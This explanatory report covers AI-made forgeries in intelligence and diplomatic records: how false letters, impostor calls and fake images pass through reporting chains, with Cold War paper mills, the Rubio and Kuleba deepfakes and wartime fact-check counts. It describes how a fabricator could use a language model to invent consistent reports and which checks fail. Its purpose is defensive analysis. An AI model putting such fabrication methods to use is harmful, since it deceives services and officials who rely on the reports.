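# AI-Made Forgeries in Intelligence and Diplomatic Records

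## How a report becomes an official record

A forgery is a document, recording or image made or altered to pass as something it is not. Forgeries have long been a hazard for intelligence services and foreign ministries. Both act on written reports, and most people who read those reports never see the letter, recording or conversation behind them. Both also keep their reports for decades, so a false item can affect a decision the week it arrives and a historian's account a generation later.

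Synthetic media is text, audio, images or video that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. A fabricator is a human source who gives an intelligence service invented information. These categories only partly overlap. A fabricator can lie for years without producing a document, a forger can use a photocopier and a stolen stamp instead of AI, and much synthetic media deceives nobody because its makers label it.

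As of December 2026, no AI-made forgery is publicly known to have corrupted a classified record. The lack of public cases is weaker evidence than it would be in an open field, because outsiders cannot search classified files and intelligence services rarely announce that a forgery fooled them. The best-documented forgery cases, including the Niger uranium papers of the early 2000s, predate generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request.

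### A forged letter, from source to archive

Suppose somebody forges a two-page letter on a foreign ministry's letterhead, in which a deputy minister agrees to sell missile parts to a country under sanctions. Intelligence services differ in their procedures, but most would put such a letter through much the same stages.

The letter first reaches the service at a meeting. A source shows it to a case officer, the intelligence officer who recruits and runs human sources, and says that a cousin borrowed it from the ministry's registry and has to put it back. The officer photographs both pages, so the service now has an image, the officer's notes and the source's story. It cannot examine the paper, ink, watermark or stamp, or check the ministry's register to see whether the reference number belongs to another letter. If the source had sent a digital file, the service would also have its metadata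 (hidden details such as the creation date and the software used), but a printout or screenshot of the file would not preserve it.

The officer then writes a raw report, which gives one source's account before analysts have weighed it against others. Readers usually get a translation or summary of the letter and a short description of the source, perhaps "a source with indirect access whose reliability is not established". The service withholds the source's name because revealing it could get the source killed. The name, the payments and the cousin all stay in an operational file that few analysts can open. Translation can also hide signs of forgery. A real deputy minister would have used the correct form of address and cited the right decree, but a translator can turn a clumsy imitation and a genuine letter into the same tidy English. US analysts read descriptions of the Niger papers months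 before they received the papers themselves.

Next the service may share the report with a foreign partner, which knows the sender as a liaison service, meaning a foreign intelligence service that shares its reporting. The partner learns even less about the source and may not know whether the sender has one source or several. It reissues the claim in its own format and under its own number. If a third service receives the claim from both, it has two reports from respected agencies, both based on the same forged letter. This is called circular reporting, in which one original claim returns through several channels and looks like independent confirmation.

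Overlapping channels can also expose a fraud if somebody compares them. In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the US wartime intelligence agency, acquired invented reports about the Vatican from two separate sources. Both sets came from Virgilio Scattolini, a former journalist. Having both helped the counterintelligence officer James Angleton establish that the reports were false, but by then President Roosevelt had already received some of them as genuine.

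Analysts combine many raw reports into an assessment, known as finished intelligence. The letter may appear there only as a clause ("documentary reporting indicates") with a report number in a footnote. Readers see a judgement with a stated level of confidence but cannot tell how much of it rests on the letter. *Case Study*, the chapter on Iraq in the 2005 report of the US presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, describes in detail how this goes wrong. It examines the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which summarised the US agencies' views. Most agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They were wrong, and the commission concluded that the estimate had not made clear how thin the evidence was.

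Virtually all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one fabricator, code-named Curveball. CIA analysts gave his stories too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed. The case did not involve generative AI, but the same habit would make a forged letter more convincing.

Senior officials read even shorter reports. The President's Daily Brief is a set of short articles that the US president receives each morning, and the commissioners found faults in its format. The articles had little space to explain doubts, and the headlines had none. A run of daily articles on one subject gave the impression of confirmation even when they all relied on a single source. By this stage, the forged letter may have become a headline reading "Ministry approves missile sale". Doubts that arise later may not reach the same officials. Secretary of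 State Colin Powell was trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the UN Security Council on Iraq's weapons, but the serious doubts that had arisen about Curveball never reached him.

The photograph is kept in the operational file, the raw report in a database, the partner's reissue in another country's system, and the assessment and the briefing article elsewhere. Anyone who later proves the letter false has to track down every version. In 2002 the US agencies had no uniform requirement to recall or reissue reports from a source who turned out to be a fabricator. The commissioners found that information from one such source went into Powell's speech almost a year after officials had discredited the source.

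Officials may declassify the record decades later. They commonly black out the description of the source and any reference to a liaison service, which a historian would need to suspect a forgery. Even the type of document can be hard to identify. In July 2026 The Steady State, a group of former officials, disputed President Trump's account of a partly redacted "CIA Note" on China that the White House had published. In *Documents Released in Conjunction with President Trump's Speech* (2026), they questioned whether the note was the finished, professional analysis he had implied. Their assessment is preliminary and contested, and like any outside reader, they worked only from the published copy. AI plays no known part in the dispute.

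A public release also gives forgers something to imitate. The Pentagon began publishing UFO files on 8 May 2026, and less than a week later a memo about an "unidentified humanoid" was circulating on X as one of them. Lead Stories' *Memo About 'Unidentified Humanoid' Is NOT Real Department Of War Document* (2026) reports that a search of the official site found no sign of the incident. The memo was dated January 1994 and headed "Department of War", a name the department did not use that year. It is unknown whether AI made the memo, because a page of mostly text gives too little visual information to tell.

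### A telephone call, from handset to archive

Diplomatic records often begin with less. When a deputy foreign minister telephones an ambassador to say that his government will not oppose a troop deployment, there may be no recording, and the earliest document is somebody's memory of the call. The ambassador or a note-taker writes it up. The embassy turns the note into a cable, an official message between a foreign ministry and its embassies, kept as a record. The ministry files the cable and eventually passes it to an archive. Practice varies from ministry to ministry, but a typical case looks like this:

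| Stage | What remains | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone call | A log entry with the time and perhaps the number | The voice, unless somebody records it |
| Written note | The substance, a few remembered phrases, the name the caller gave | Tone, pauses, an interpreter's choices |
| Cable | A summary, the ambassador's comment, a list of recipients | Most of the note, and any unease the note-taker felt |
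| Archive | The cable, sometimes the note | The telephone log and the people who could explain it |

The White House memorandum of the July 2019 call between Presidents Trump and Zelensky includes a caution that it is not a verbatim transcript and is based on the notes and recollections of staff who listened. A cable that summarises such a memorandum need not repeat the caution.

Suppose an ambassador takes a call from an impostor, writes an honest note of it and reports it by cable. The cable is genuine, and an archivist who checks its number and signature will find nothing wrong. But it misidentifies the speaker, so the promises it reports lack the authority they appear to have. A forged letter leaves at least a photograph in an operational file, whereas a false call may leave nothing to re-examine. An embassy can partly make up for this by recording the caller's phone number, how the call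 came about and whether anyone called the ministry back.

### What generative AI changes

Generative AI mainly changes the start of both chains, where the false item enters. One person with a laptop can now produce what used to take a forger's skill, and the tenth version of a document takes hardly more effort than the first. AI can write fluently in foreign languages and in a convincing style. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create fake journalist personas for stories in US media, according to OpenAI findings that Langmoen describes in *How Iranian Operatives Used AI To Publish Fake Stories In US Media*. AI can also imitate voices and faces. US prosecutors have accused two Israelis of joining a network that used such imitations to impersonate executives and lawyers in a $129 million fraud, Edelson (2026) reports in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*. AI can fabricate supporting evidence too.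 A Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to build a research institute complete with papers, an index and the names of real experts who had never agreed to appear, although its posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

All of these examples come from fraud and public propaganda. Mulligan (2026), a former case officer now at the research organisation RAND, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the same tools will trouble secret reporting. An agent could give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of the office, the substance of its work and his own past reports, and get back plausible stories to sell. In a country that watches its citizens' internet use, he could reduce the risk by running the model on his own machine. He could make the stories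 more persuasive by adding details of the case officer's personality and usual questions. Mulligan also expects these tools to create new fabricators. Many officials have job titles that suggest access to secrets and would welcome a second income, but few have the storytelling skill to keep up a false persona through months of vetting.

Mulligan adds that until now, fabricators who produced convincing photographs, videos or documents had an intelligence agency behind them. This is a little overstated for documents, since from 1963 a Liberian teenager, Lemuel Walker, repeatedly forged papers on the letterhead of the White House and other US agencies to support tales of coups and invasions in Africa. The change AI brings looks larger for video and voices, which amateurs at that time could not fake well.

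The reporting chain makes AI's contribution harder to spot. Software that looks for traces of AI generation needs the original file, but by the raw-report stage most readers have only a translated paragraph. AI can also introduce false content later, without a forger, when an analyst uses a chatbot to interpret or summarise material.

### Documented cases and forecasts

The closest known case of AI-made forgeries reaching an intelligence service comes from Israel. In February 2026 prosecutors indicted two brothers in their twenties from the Jerusalem area who had allegedly been in touch with an Iranian agent over the messaging app Telegram during 2025, according to Ynetnews' *Two brothers charged with spying for Iran*. The indictment says they posed as one man about to join Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. To win the agent's trust, they invented a friend already serving there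 and used AI to make his photograph and official-looking papers, The Jewish Chronicle reported. They also allegedly sent fake strike plans. Israel National News described an AI-generated report meant to "prove" Israel's link to the death of President Ebrahim Raisi in a 2024 helicopter crash.

The brothers received more than 100,000 shekels and used tools including ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, according to The Jerusalem Post. They allegedly forged another document to incriminate a real Iranian citizen, though it is unclear whether they used AI for that one. These are all still allegations. The payments suggest that the agent thought the material was worth buying, but it is not public whether Iran's service filed, circulated or discarded it.

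The second case involved AI but no forgery or intent to deceive. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and commanders planned to intercept the ship (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest (*US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'*, Raw Story, 2026). Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked harder at the analyst's report and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo (CNN extract in *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War*, Slashdot, 2026). The case is still relevant to forgeries because a false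 claim passed through the reporting system and nearly led to an armed operation before anyone checked the underlying material.

The story also changed between newsrooms. CNN reported that officials discovered the error in the analyst's work. A day later, a careless sentence in The Jerusalem Post's summary, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, credited the analyst with discovering it.

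False material has reached unclassified official documents too. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from CISAC, Stanford's international security centre, lists three government or agency publications between May 2025 and April 2026 that relied partly on nonexistent research. By one count, 26 of 492 footnotes in a threat report from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were incorrect. Outside researchers described the faulty references as AI-generated "or otherwise erroneous", so it is unclear how many came from AI. Deliberate AI-made forgeries of official papers also circulate in public. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Police Document Spreads Misinformation in Romania* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, records one from January 2026.

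Larger effects on secret records are still forecasts. Mulligan imagines a state whose security service generates ten fake telephone calls, full of careful disinformation, for every real one worth intercepting. An eavesdropping service would then have one genuine call in every eleven. Mulligan suggests using human agents, who may know that a call took place even if they do not know what anyone said. That helps only where such an agent exists and is honest, and Mulligan warns that AI will make dishonest agents harder to catch. The article is advice on what services ought to do and makes few claims about current operations. Its statement that agents "may already be using AI to fabricate information" is a suspicion, unsupported by any named case.

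## False human sources and impostor callers

Agents had reasons to invent secrets long before AI. Mulligan lists four: an agent may have lost access to real information, fear that the service will drop him, want more money, or have secretly gone over to the other side. Only the last involves a hostile service, and the first can happen to an honest agent. Suppose an official who has reported truthfully for five years moves from the missile directorate to the pensions office. His payments depend on his reports, so he stretches what he remembers, and after some months he starts to invent. In the past he would probably have run out of material or contradicted himself, but now he can have a language model continue the reports.

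### Why vetting gets harder

Vetting a source means checking that he is who he says he is and could know what he reports. Mulligan argues that AI makes invented reporting harder to detect with these checks, but does not assess each check separately. AI probably weakens some of them much more than others.

Consistency is the easiest sign of a truthful source for a model to fake. An officer can ask a source the same question twice, months apart, because liars forget details. But a model that has all the earlier reports can keep the story consistent and help the agent rehearse before each meeting. Checking a story against public information also becomes less useful, since a model trained on public text will tend to produce stories that agree with it. Such agreement misled people before AI. *Émigré intelligence reporting* (Stout, 2007), a history of exile sources, retells an argument inside the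 CIA about Curveball, who fabricated the reports of mobile weapons plants in Iraq. An analyst defended him because she had confirmed much of his information on the internet, and the operations officer replied that Curveball had got it from the internet too.

Supporting papers are also cheaper to fake, as the charges against the two Jerusalem brothers suggest.

However, a language model cannot give an agent access. In the mid-2000s US Congressman Curt Weldon promoted an Iranian exile in Paris, known as "Ali", who warned of Iranian terrorist attacks and wanted money for the details. The CIA turned him down. Its former Paris chief complained that Ali would not show that he had contacts with real access, and that none of his predictions had come true. Ali also said that much of his information came from Manucher Ghorbanifar, whom the CIA had already denounced to other agencies as a fabricator.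 Stout thinks it impossible to know whether Ali was a fraud, honest but misinformed, or honest and well informed. A language model could have improved Ali's prose, but it could not have produced a contact for an officer to meet or made his predictions come true.

Mulligan's evidence that models can generate plausible false intelligence is indirect, since it comes from research on misinformation in healthcare. He also expects AI to help services check their agents, so the technology could end up favoring either the services or the people deceiving them.

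### The paper mills of the early Cold War

The early Cold War gives some idea of how much invented reporting intelligence services can take in, even without AI. After 1945 the United States needed information about the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, where its own services had few agents. Refugees and exiled officers offered to supply it, and several Western services paid them.

Some sellers worked alone. Bohumil Svoboda, a Czech mining engineer, escaped in 1948 and in August 1950 handed over the text of a supposed treaty giving the Soviet Union rights to Czechoslovak uranium. He supplied 76 more reports over the next two months. He claimed sources in Czechoslovak ministries, the Soviet Atomic Institute and Marshal Zhukov's staff, and eventually reported that China was planning to invade Taiwan. In September 1952 the FBI reported that he had admitted inventing it all. He had taken the names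 from people he knew and from newspapers, and he wanted money to get out of a crowded camp for displaced persons.

Some false sources were organisations, which the CIA called paper mills. In the late 1950s, an article in the agency's classified journal, published under the name Arness, defined them as sources that mainly aimed to spread their reports as widely as possible, usually to promote an exile political cause. The reports mixed true information, press material, propaganda and invention. Arness used "fabricator" for a source that had no real agents and invented or exaggerated its information.

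The Association of Hungarian Veterans (MHBK) shows how a real network could turn into a paper mill. Its leaders were former officers, and it had some genuine contacts inside Hungary. In 1947 it offered its services to the US Army's Counterintelligence Corps without mentioning that it was already supplying the British and the French. The Americans found out from British colleagues who were buying the same material. In 1949 Hungarian security arrested the group's courier and two generals he had recruited. In January 1950 Hungarian agents murdered the head of its spy network, who apparently kept the whole network in his head. By that October the CIA had information that the resistance groups were virtually extinct, but the MHBK kept selling. It had lost its access but still had people to pay, which combines the first and third motives on Mulligan's list.

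Arness argued that exile leaders also had a political interest in reports that encouraged hostility towards the Soviet bloc, because they could return to power only after a war that the West won.

CIA officer Walter Jessel found exile groups selling slightly different versions of one report to several US agencies, each of which passed its version to its own policymakers. He then studied the MHBK and concluded that the group had fabricated much of its intelligence. In August 1951 he briefed the heads of US intelligence, and the Air Force's intelligence chief asked who in the Air Force could be buying "this crap".

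The CIA followed with a wider study in February 1952, covering 18 cases, including that of Scattolini, the former journalist whose invented Vatican reports had reached Roosevelt. Six of the cases were paper mills, six were fabricators and five were hybrids. Only the remaining one looked like a planned Soviet provocation, but the CIA warned that the agencies' failure to coordinate let Moscow plant material in US channels whenever it chose.

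Arness wrote that "more than half of all the material received" on several high-priority countries came from fabricators and paper mills. Genuine sources were scarcest in those countries, so the share cannot be applied to US reporting as a whole. Richard Helms, later the CIA's director, recalled that dealing with fabricators took a third of the agency's operational effort in Austria in 1951. His figure is a recollection and covers only one country, but it reflects time that officers could not spend building real networks, which a count of false reports does not measure.

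The 1952 study also suggests which defences might survive AI. It concluded that officers detected fabrication and false confirmation only when they investigated the source and the route by which the information travelled, as well as reading the reports. The agencies were to tell sellers that they could no longer keep their sub-sources secret. CIA's *Paper Mills, Fabrications, and Source Control* (1952), a one-page memo of 11 June, records that several CIA offices had already agreed draft regulations. The agencies promptly approved the general plan for a shared register but needed five years to settle the details. From May 1957 the Interagency Source Register held a central file of clandestine sources so that two agencies would not unknowingly recruit the same person. It also recorded why an agency had dropped a source.

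A modern mill could use a language model to write a different version for every buyer, with new sub-sources, a new format and different minor errors. A reader looking for repeated wording would miss the connection, but a register would still work because it matches people. High volume is not new, since Svoboda produced more than one report a day by hand.

The register did not end the problem either. Between March 2000 and September 2003 the US State Department gave nearly $33 million to a foundation of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, and much of it paid for an intelligence collection programme. In 2004 anonymous US officials said they suspected the group of feeding information to at least eight foreign intelligence services so that the services would confirm one another's reports. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged in late 2003 that almost all the programme's pre-war intelligence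 was useless. The CIA concluded that the group's sources with whom it had dealt directly had little or no effect on its pre-war analyses.

### Messages from a false Marco Rubio

A fabricator gives false information, usually under his real identity, while an impostor lies about who he is and may give information that is harmless or even true. Mulligan separates these problems when he discusses dead drops, hidden places where an agent leaves material for an officer to collect. A properly run dead drop assures the officer that the material came from the agent, but the agent may still be lying or mistaken.

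Mulligan also gives a simple model of how a listener should respond when technology makes speech more persuasive. The listener holds a degree of belief, B, in a proposition, p, and then hears a speech, S. S is the sum of a part that tracks whether p is true and a part that is pure persuasion, but the listener hears only the sum. As the persuasive part grows, the listener should let S change B less. Mulligan has tailored messages in mind, but the model also fits an imitated voice, which makes a statement more convincing without making it more likely to be true.

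In mid-June 2025 somebody opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov. Signal users choose their own display names, so the account's owner did not need access to that email address. CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted at least five people outside the department, including three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two of them and sent one a text message inviting them to talk on the app.

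The State Department described the impersonation of Marco Rubio in a cable to all its posts. Its officials thought the impostor probably wanted to use AI-generated text and voice messages to gain access to information or accounts. The Reuters account in KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* dates the cable to 3 July and reports that the department suggested staff warn outside partners. One official told the Associated Press that the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated" (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

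It is not public who sent the messages, what they said, which ministers received them or how the department established that AI had made the voice. The sender apparently wanted to steal information, and there is no sign of an attempt to plant a false statement in a ministry's files. But a minister's office that logged a voicemail from "Secretary Rubio" in June would have had a false entry in its records for two weeks or more before the warning went out.

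Two other campaigns around that time are easy to confuse with this one. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that someone had impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in calls and messages to prominent people. The voice may have been AI-generated, and the impostor seemed to have the contacts from Wiles's phone. The other campaign began in April, when an actor whom industry partners linked to Russian intelligence posed by email as a State Department official to get into private Gmail accounts. The impostor knew the department's naming conventions well. No public report of this campaign mentions AI.

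### The false Kuleba and the false Umerov

In September 2024 Senator Ben Cardin, then chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, received an email requesting a Zoom call that appeared to come from Dmytro Kuleba, who had just stepped down as Ukraine's foreign minister. According to a notice from the Senate's security office, which Punchbowl News and other US outlets reported that month, the man on the screen looked and sounded like Kuleba, whom Cardin had met before. He then asked politically charged questions about the coming US election and pressed Cardin for an opinion on firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin and his staff thought this was out of character and ended the call. The State Department then confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

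The press described the call as a deepfake, and the security office considered it unusually sophisticated. The face and voice seemed genuine, but the caller's behaviour exposed him. A more patient impostor who exchanged pleasantries for ten minutes and asked one useful question might not have raised suspicion.

Another impostor posed as a Ukrainian official without showing a face. In the Intercept article *OpenAI Fooled by Russian Pranksters Into Thinking They Were Speaking to Ukrainian Official*, Biddle (2026) reported that three OpenAI staff spent 17 minutes on a video call with a man they took for Rustem Umerov, head of Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service. They were Sasha Baker, who runs national security policy, Caroline Zier, who leads strategic initiatives, and Ben Crampton, who works on European national security. Baker and Zier had held senior Pentagon posts. The callers were Vovan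 and Lexus, a Russian comedy duo who have tricked public figures since 2011. Their pranks often suit Russian foreign policy, but they deny working with the government.

The callers described their preparations in an interview with Red Star News, a Chinese outlet, carried in 凤凰网's *两名俄罗斯人冒充乌情报局长，与OpenAI高管对话，大谈提供军事AI可能* (2026). They first approached a senior Ukrainian official in San Francisco who was already building links with OpenAI. The official believed he was dealing with Umerov, offered to arrange a meeting and sent them a briefing paper in Ukrainian on bringing advanced AI models into the country's defence. After several weeks Crampton sent the invitation. The callers kept their camera off throughout the call, and Zier remarked that it was good to hear Umerov's voice again, even without seeing him.

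That account of the preparations comes from the pranksters, who have an interest in making it sound easy. OpenAI has confirmed that the prank happened, and says it investigated with the relevant authorities and has acted to prevent a repeat. No public report says the callers used AI. In Вести.ru's *Вован и Лексус рассказали, как разыграли руководство OpenAI*, a Russian state media report, the pranksters credit the old skill of convincing impersonation.

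The call gave the impostors real information. Crampton said many senior people at the company had reservations about military uses of its technology. According to *OpenAI Leadership Gets Fooled by Pranksters Pretending to be Ukrainian Officials* (Wilkins, 2026), he described his team's task as explaining to them that the line between offence and defence can be blurred. He also mentioned a Washington colleague, formerly with a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, who handled contacts there. Another impostor could use that detail to sound like an insider.

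### What the files would show

If the false Umerov had called a foreign ministry instead, its files would contain an introduction from a real Ukrainian official, a genuine briefing paper, a calendar invitation from a real desk officer and an honest note of the conversation. Every document would have the right author and date, and they would all agree. But none would be independent evidence that Umerov took part, because they would all depend on the same mistaken introduction, which makes this a case of circular reporting within a single file.

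A second false record might exist in Kyiv if the go-between reported that he had put Umerov in touch with the ministry. Only someone there with access to both that report and Umerov's diary could expose the fraud by comparing them.

The note should be kept once the fraud is known, because the ministry's officials did say what it attributes to them, and a historian could properly use their half of the conversation. The entry needs a new description, such as "conversation with an unidentified person posing as Umerov", and the go-between's papers need the same correction.

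The impostor may hold the only recording of a call, and may edit it. Vovan and Lexus have published many such calls, and institutions have responded differently. After a caller posing as Volodymyr Zelensky spoke to President Macron for about 15 minutes in 2019, the French presidency neither confirmed nor denied the recording. When another false Zelensky reached Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, in 2023, the Fed said that the published video appeared to have been edited. AlterNet's *'A bit hairy'* describes how Jason Leopold of Bloomberg News later used a freedom of information request to find out more about that call. In June 2024 the British Foreign Office itself disclosed that someone posing as former Ukrainian president Petro Poroshenko had spoken to Foreign Secretary David Cameron. If an institution says nothing, later readers may have only the prankster's version,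 but a disclosure like this at least gives future archivists a dated statement to compare with the official note of the call.

### Would call-backs and code words have worked?

In a call-back, the person who receives a call or message contacts the supposed sender through a number or office found independently of that call or message. A code word is a secret that two people agree on in advance and ask for when in doubt.

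| Case | Use of AI | Call-back | Code word |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Rubio, 2025 | Text and voice, according to the State Department | Should work: the minister's staff ring the State Department or the US embassy | Works only if Rubio and that minister had agreed one |
| False Kuleba, 2024 | Reported as a deepfake video call | Worked, but only after the conversation | Works only if Kuleba and Cardin had agreed one |
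| False Umerov, 2026 | None reported | Fails if it goes to the go-between, works if it goes to Umerov's office | Works only if Umerov had agreed one with OpenAI |
| Fabricator using a language model | Alleged in the Jerusalem case | Little use, since the source will answer | Little use, since the source knows the word |

The Umerov case shows most clearly how a sensible check can fail. A careful person at OpenAI might have telephoned the official in San Francisco and received an honest but mistaken assurance that the meeting was genuine. A call-back has to reach the office of the person who is supposed to be speaking. Asking the false Umerov to turn on his camera might have ended that prank, but the same request would not have exposed the false Kuleba, who appeared on video.

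If an impostor controls the real person's phone or mailbox, a message sent there to confirm a meeting goes to the impostor, who can confirm it. The Gmail campaign of April 2025 aimed at this kind of lasting access. The impostor can also search old messages for a code word that the two sides agreed by email. The call-back should therefore use a different channel from the original contact, preferably a switchboard or duty officer, and the two people should agree the code word face to face.

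Code words also become less reliable with time. When French intelligence investigated the MHBK's security in 1951, it found that the couriers always used the same routes and recognition signs. Hungarian security had by then turned one of those couriers, so the signs no longer proved that a courier was genuine. A foreign minister would also have to agree on code words with well over a hundred counterparts, who change whenever governments do. Code words therefore work much better between an officer and an agent, or between two officials who talk every week, than for a first call from a newly appointed minister.

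Nobody yet knows how often either check works. The known cases came to light because the target grew suspicious, a government issued a warning or the caller published a recording, and an impostor who wanted to stay hidden would avoid all three. Meeting in person, which Mulligan prefers, is the strongest safeguard against impostors, but a minister cannot meet every caller. An embassy can send a diplomat to the other ministry to confirm what its minister said. This takes some hours, and the note can wait until the diplomat returns.

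## Fake images and automated summaries in open-source reporting

A forger can also reach officials without using an agent or contacting a minister directly, because governments read what anyone can post. Analysts gather open-source intelligence (OSINT) by following news sites, social media and video channels, and by buying commercial satellite images. In 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, adopted a strategy to make OSINT a "first resort" for collectors and analysts, according to Federal News Network.

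### From a public post to an endnote

Under the US Army's *Army Directive 2025-15 (Use of Publicly Available Information for Intelligence Activities)* (2025), intelligence personnel who only view a public post are doing research. Once they copy, save or use it to learn about a particular person, group or place, they are collecting intelligence, and the Defense Department's collection rules apply.

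ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, a directive known as ICD 206, requires a numbered endnote whenever a judgement depends on a source, even a single tweet. The endnote gives the originator, the date and an identifier that lets a reader find the item, and it should cite the most original version available. Analysts also add a source descriptor, a short note on quality that can cover the source's access, motives and bias, and the possibility of deception.

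A companion standard, ICS 206-01, which ODNI rewrote in December 2024, applies these rules to public and commercial material. As Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* explains, an analyst who gets data from a reseller should state who created it, where it is hosted and any changes made to it. A full assessment needs notes on the quality of its sources, while a daily media summary only has to identify them. Agencies should also limit sharing of "unevaluated" open-source data, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines*.

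Good citations make a fake image easier to trace later, but they do not show that it is fake. In a crisis, agencies may issue an assessment without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. In most cases they need to keep a copy of a changeable source, such as a social media post, for only a year, although the assessment itself stays on file as a document of record. Decades later, an archive could therefore hold the assessment and a dead web address, but not the image.

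### How much wartime material was fake

Wars produce the most public evidence of this problem, because many people want pictures and few can check them. The best counts come from fact-checkers. *Israel-Iran War* (2025), a monthly brief from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), covers June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought for 12 days. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) covers March 2026, the first full month of the war that began on 28 February. The Israel Internet Association studied fact-checks of the 2025 war, and its researcher Ring summarised the results in *Ballistic Fakes*. Two more counts for 2026 come from ImageWhisperer's *Monthly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) and *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* by The Quint, an Indian news site with its own fact-checking team.

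| Monitor | Period | Sample | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDMO | June 2025 | 1,502 fact-check articles on all topics | 147 (10%) |
| Ring | The 12-day war of June 2025 | 592 fact-checks about the war | About a fifth |
| EDMO | March 2026 | 1,690 fact-check articles on all topics | 338 (20%) |
| ImageWhisperer | March 2026 | 943 fact-checked claims on all topics | 313 (33%) |
| The Quint | First 26 days of the 2026 war | One team's fact-checks | Nearly 50% |

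The two EDMO rows are the best guide to the trend because the same network used the same method for both. The AI share it reported doubled in nine months. The other rows are hard to compare. Several organisations may write about the same fake, so these figures measure fact-checkers' work, not the number of separate fakes. They also cannot show what share of all war footage was false, since fact-checkers pick out suspicious items.

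Older forms of deception were still more common than AI fakes in 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that more than 70% of the false content in the Israeli study was real material with a false time, place or framing. Genuine footage of an explosion in China can be passed off as footage from Israel, and AI-detection software will not flag it.

View counts are much larger and easier to misread when repeated. In June 2025 BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* reported that the three most viewed fake videos it had found had over 100 million views between them. It did not attribute all three to AI, and another clip, with 21.1 million views on TikTok, came from a flight simulator game. The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*, an opinion article, gives the 100 million figure immediately after a claim about generative AI, so readers could easily assume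 that all those views were of AI fakes.

The same article credits EDMO with finding that generative AI produced more misinformation in the 2025 war than traditional methods did. The article uses the phrase "The First AI War", the title of an essay on EDMO's website by Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking group based in Canada. The essay contains no such count, and EDMO's own figure for that month was 10% across all topics. EDMO did find that AI videos of the conflict were the most widespread false content that month, which may be the source of the claim.

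*The AI Propaganda War* (2026), a report by the commercial social media intelligence firm Cyabra, is the source of a figure of 145 million views for 2026. It identified more than 37,000 items promoting Iran's narrative between 28 February and 7 March. The report's summary calls these items AI-generated or manipulated, but elsewhere the report describes them only as pro-Iran content. It attributes 18 million potential views to posts from fake accounts. Citing "145 million views of Iranian deepfakes" would therefore go well beyond the evidence.

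### A fake satellite picture of a real base

Satellite pictures used to be unusually trustworthy among public sources. In Michigan Public's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), Jake Godin of the investigative group Bellingcat called them "kind of a safe bet" because they were hard to fake. Forgeries did exist before generative AI, such as Russia's false satellite imagery about the Malaysian airliner downed over Ukraine in 2014, which DW's *Fact check* (2026) describes. But an amateur can now take a real picture from a public map and have an AI tool add damage.

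Early in the 2026 war the Tehran Times, an English-language daily aligned with the Iranian state, posted two pictures on X that it said showed an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone strike. The post drew more than 950,000 views. The site was actually a US naval base in Manama, Bahrain. DW found that the "before" picture matched a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. AI had altered the "after" picture, changing the shapes of buildings.

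*Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026), published by the Australian news agency AAP on 3 March, also matched the pictures to the Bahrain base. A Google checking tool found the company's invisible watermark for AI content in the altered picture. BBC Verify and the fact-checking site Misbar had already debunked the claim. The war began on 28 February, so the exposure took about three days at most, which is fast for journalism but slow for a commander who wants to know that morning whether a radar still works.

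The fake was also close to the truth. Al Jazeera reported on 1 March that two missiles had hit Al Udeid, the large US air base in Qatar, and genuine satellite pictures showed damage at the Bahrain base. An analyst looking for support would have found real reports of strikes at both bases, but those reports did not confirm that Iran had destroyed a radar in Qatar.

In June 2025 the newspaper's X account had posted a video captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv", which Factnameh traced to a TikTok account that regularly made AI scenes of destruction. The newspaper left the post online after Factnameh debunked it. A source descriptor in March 2026 could have warned readers of this in one sentence. It is not publicly known whether any intelligence service or foreign ministry recorded the radar pictures as genuine.

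An official who suspects a fake may still have good reason to report it. For weeks in 2025, Iranian officials and media repeated the claim that Iran had shot down Israeli F-35 fighters, with AI-made pictures of wreckage as support, until state television withdrew it on 10 July. An embassy should tell its ministry what the host government is claiming. Its cable stays accurate as long as later readers can see that the embassy was reporting the claim, not endorsing it.

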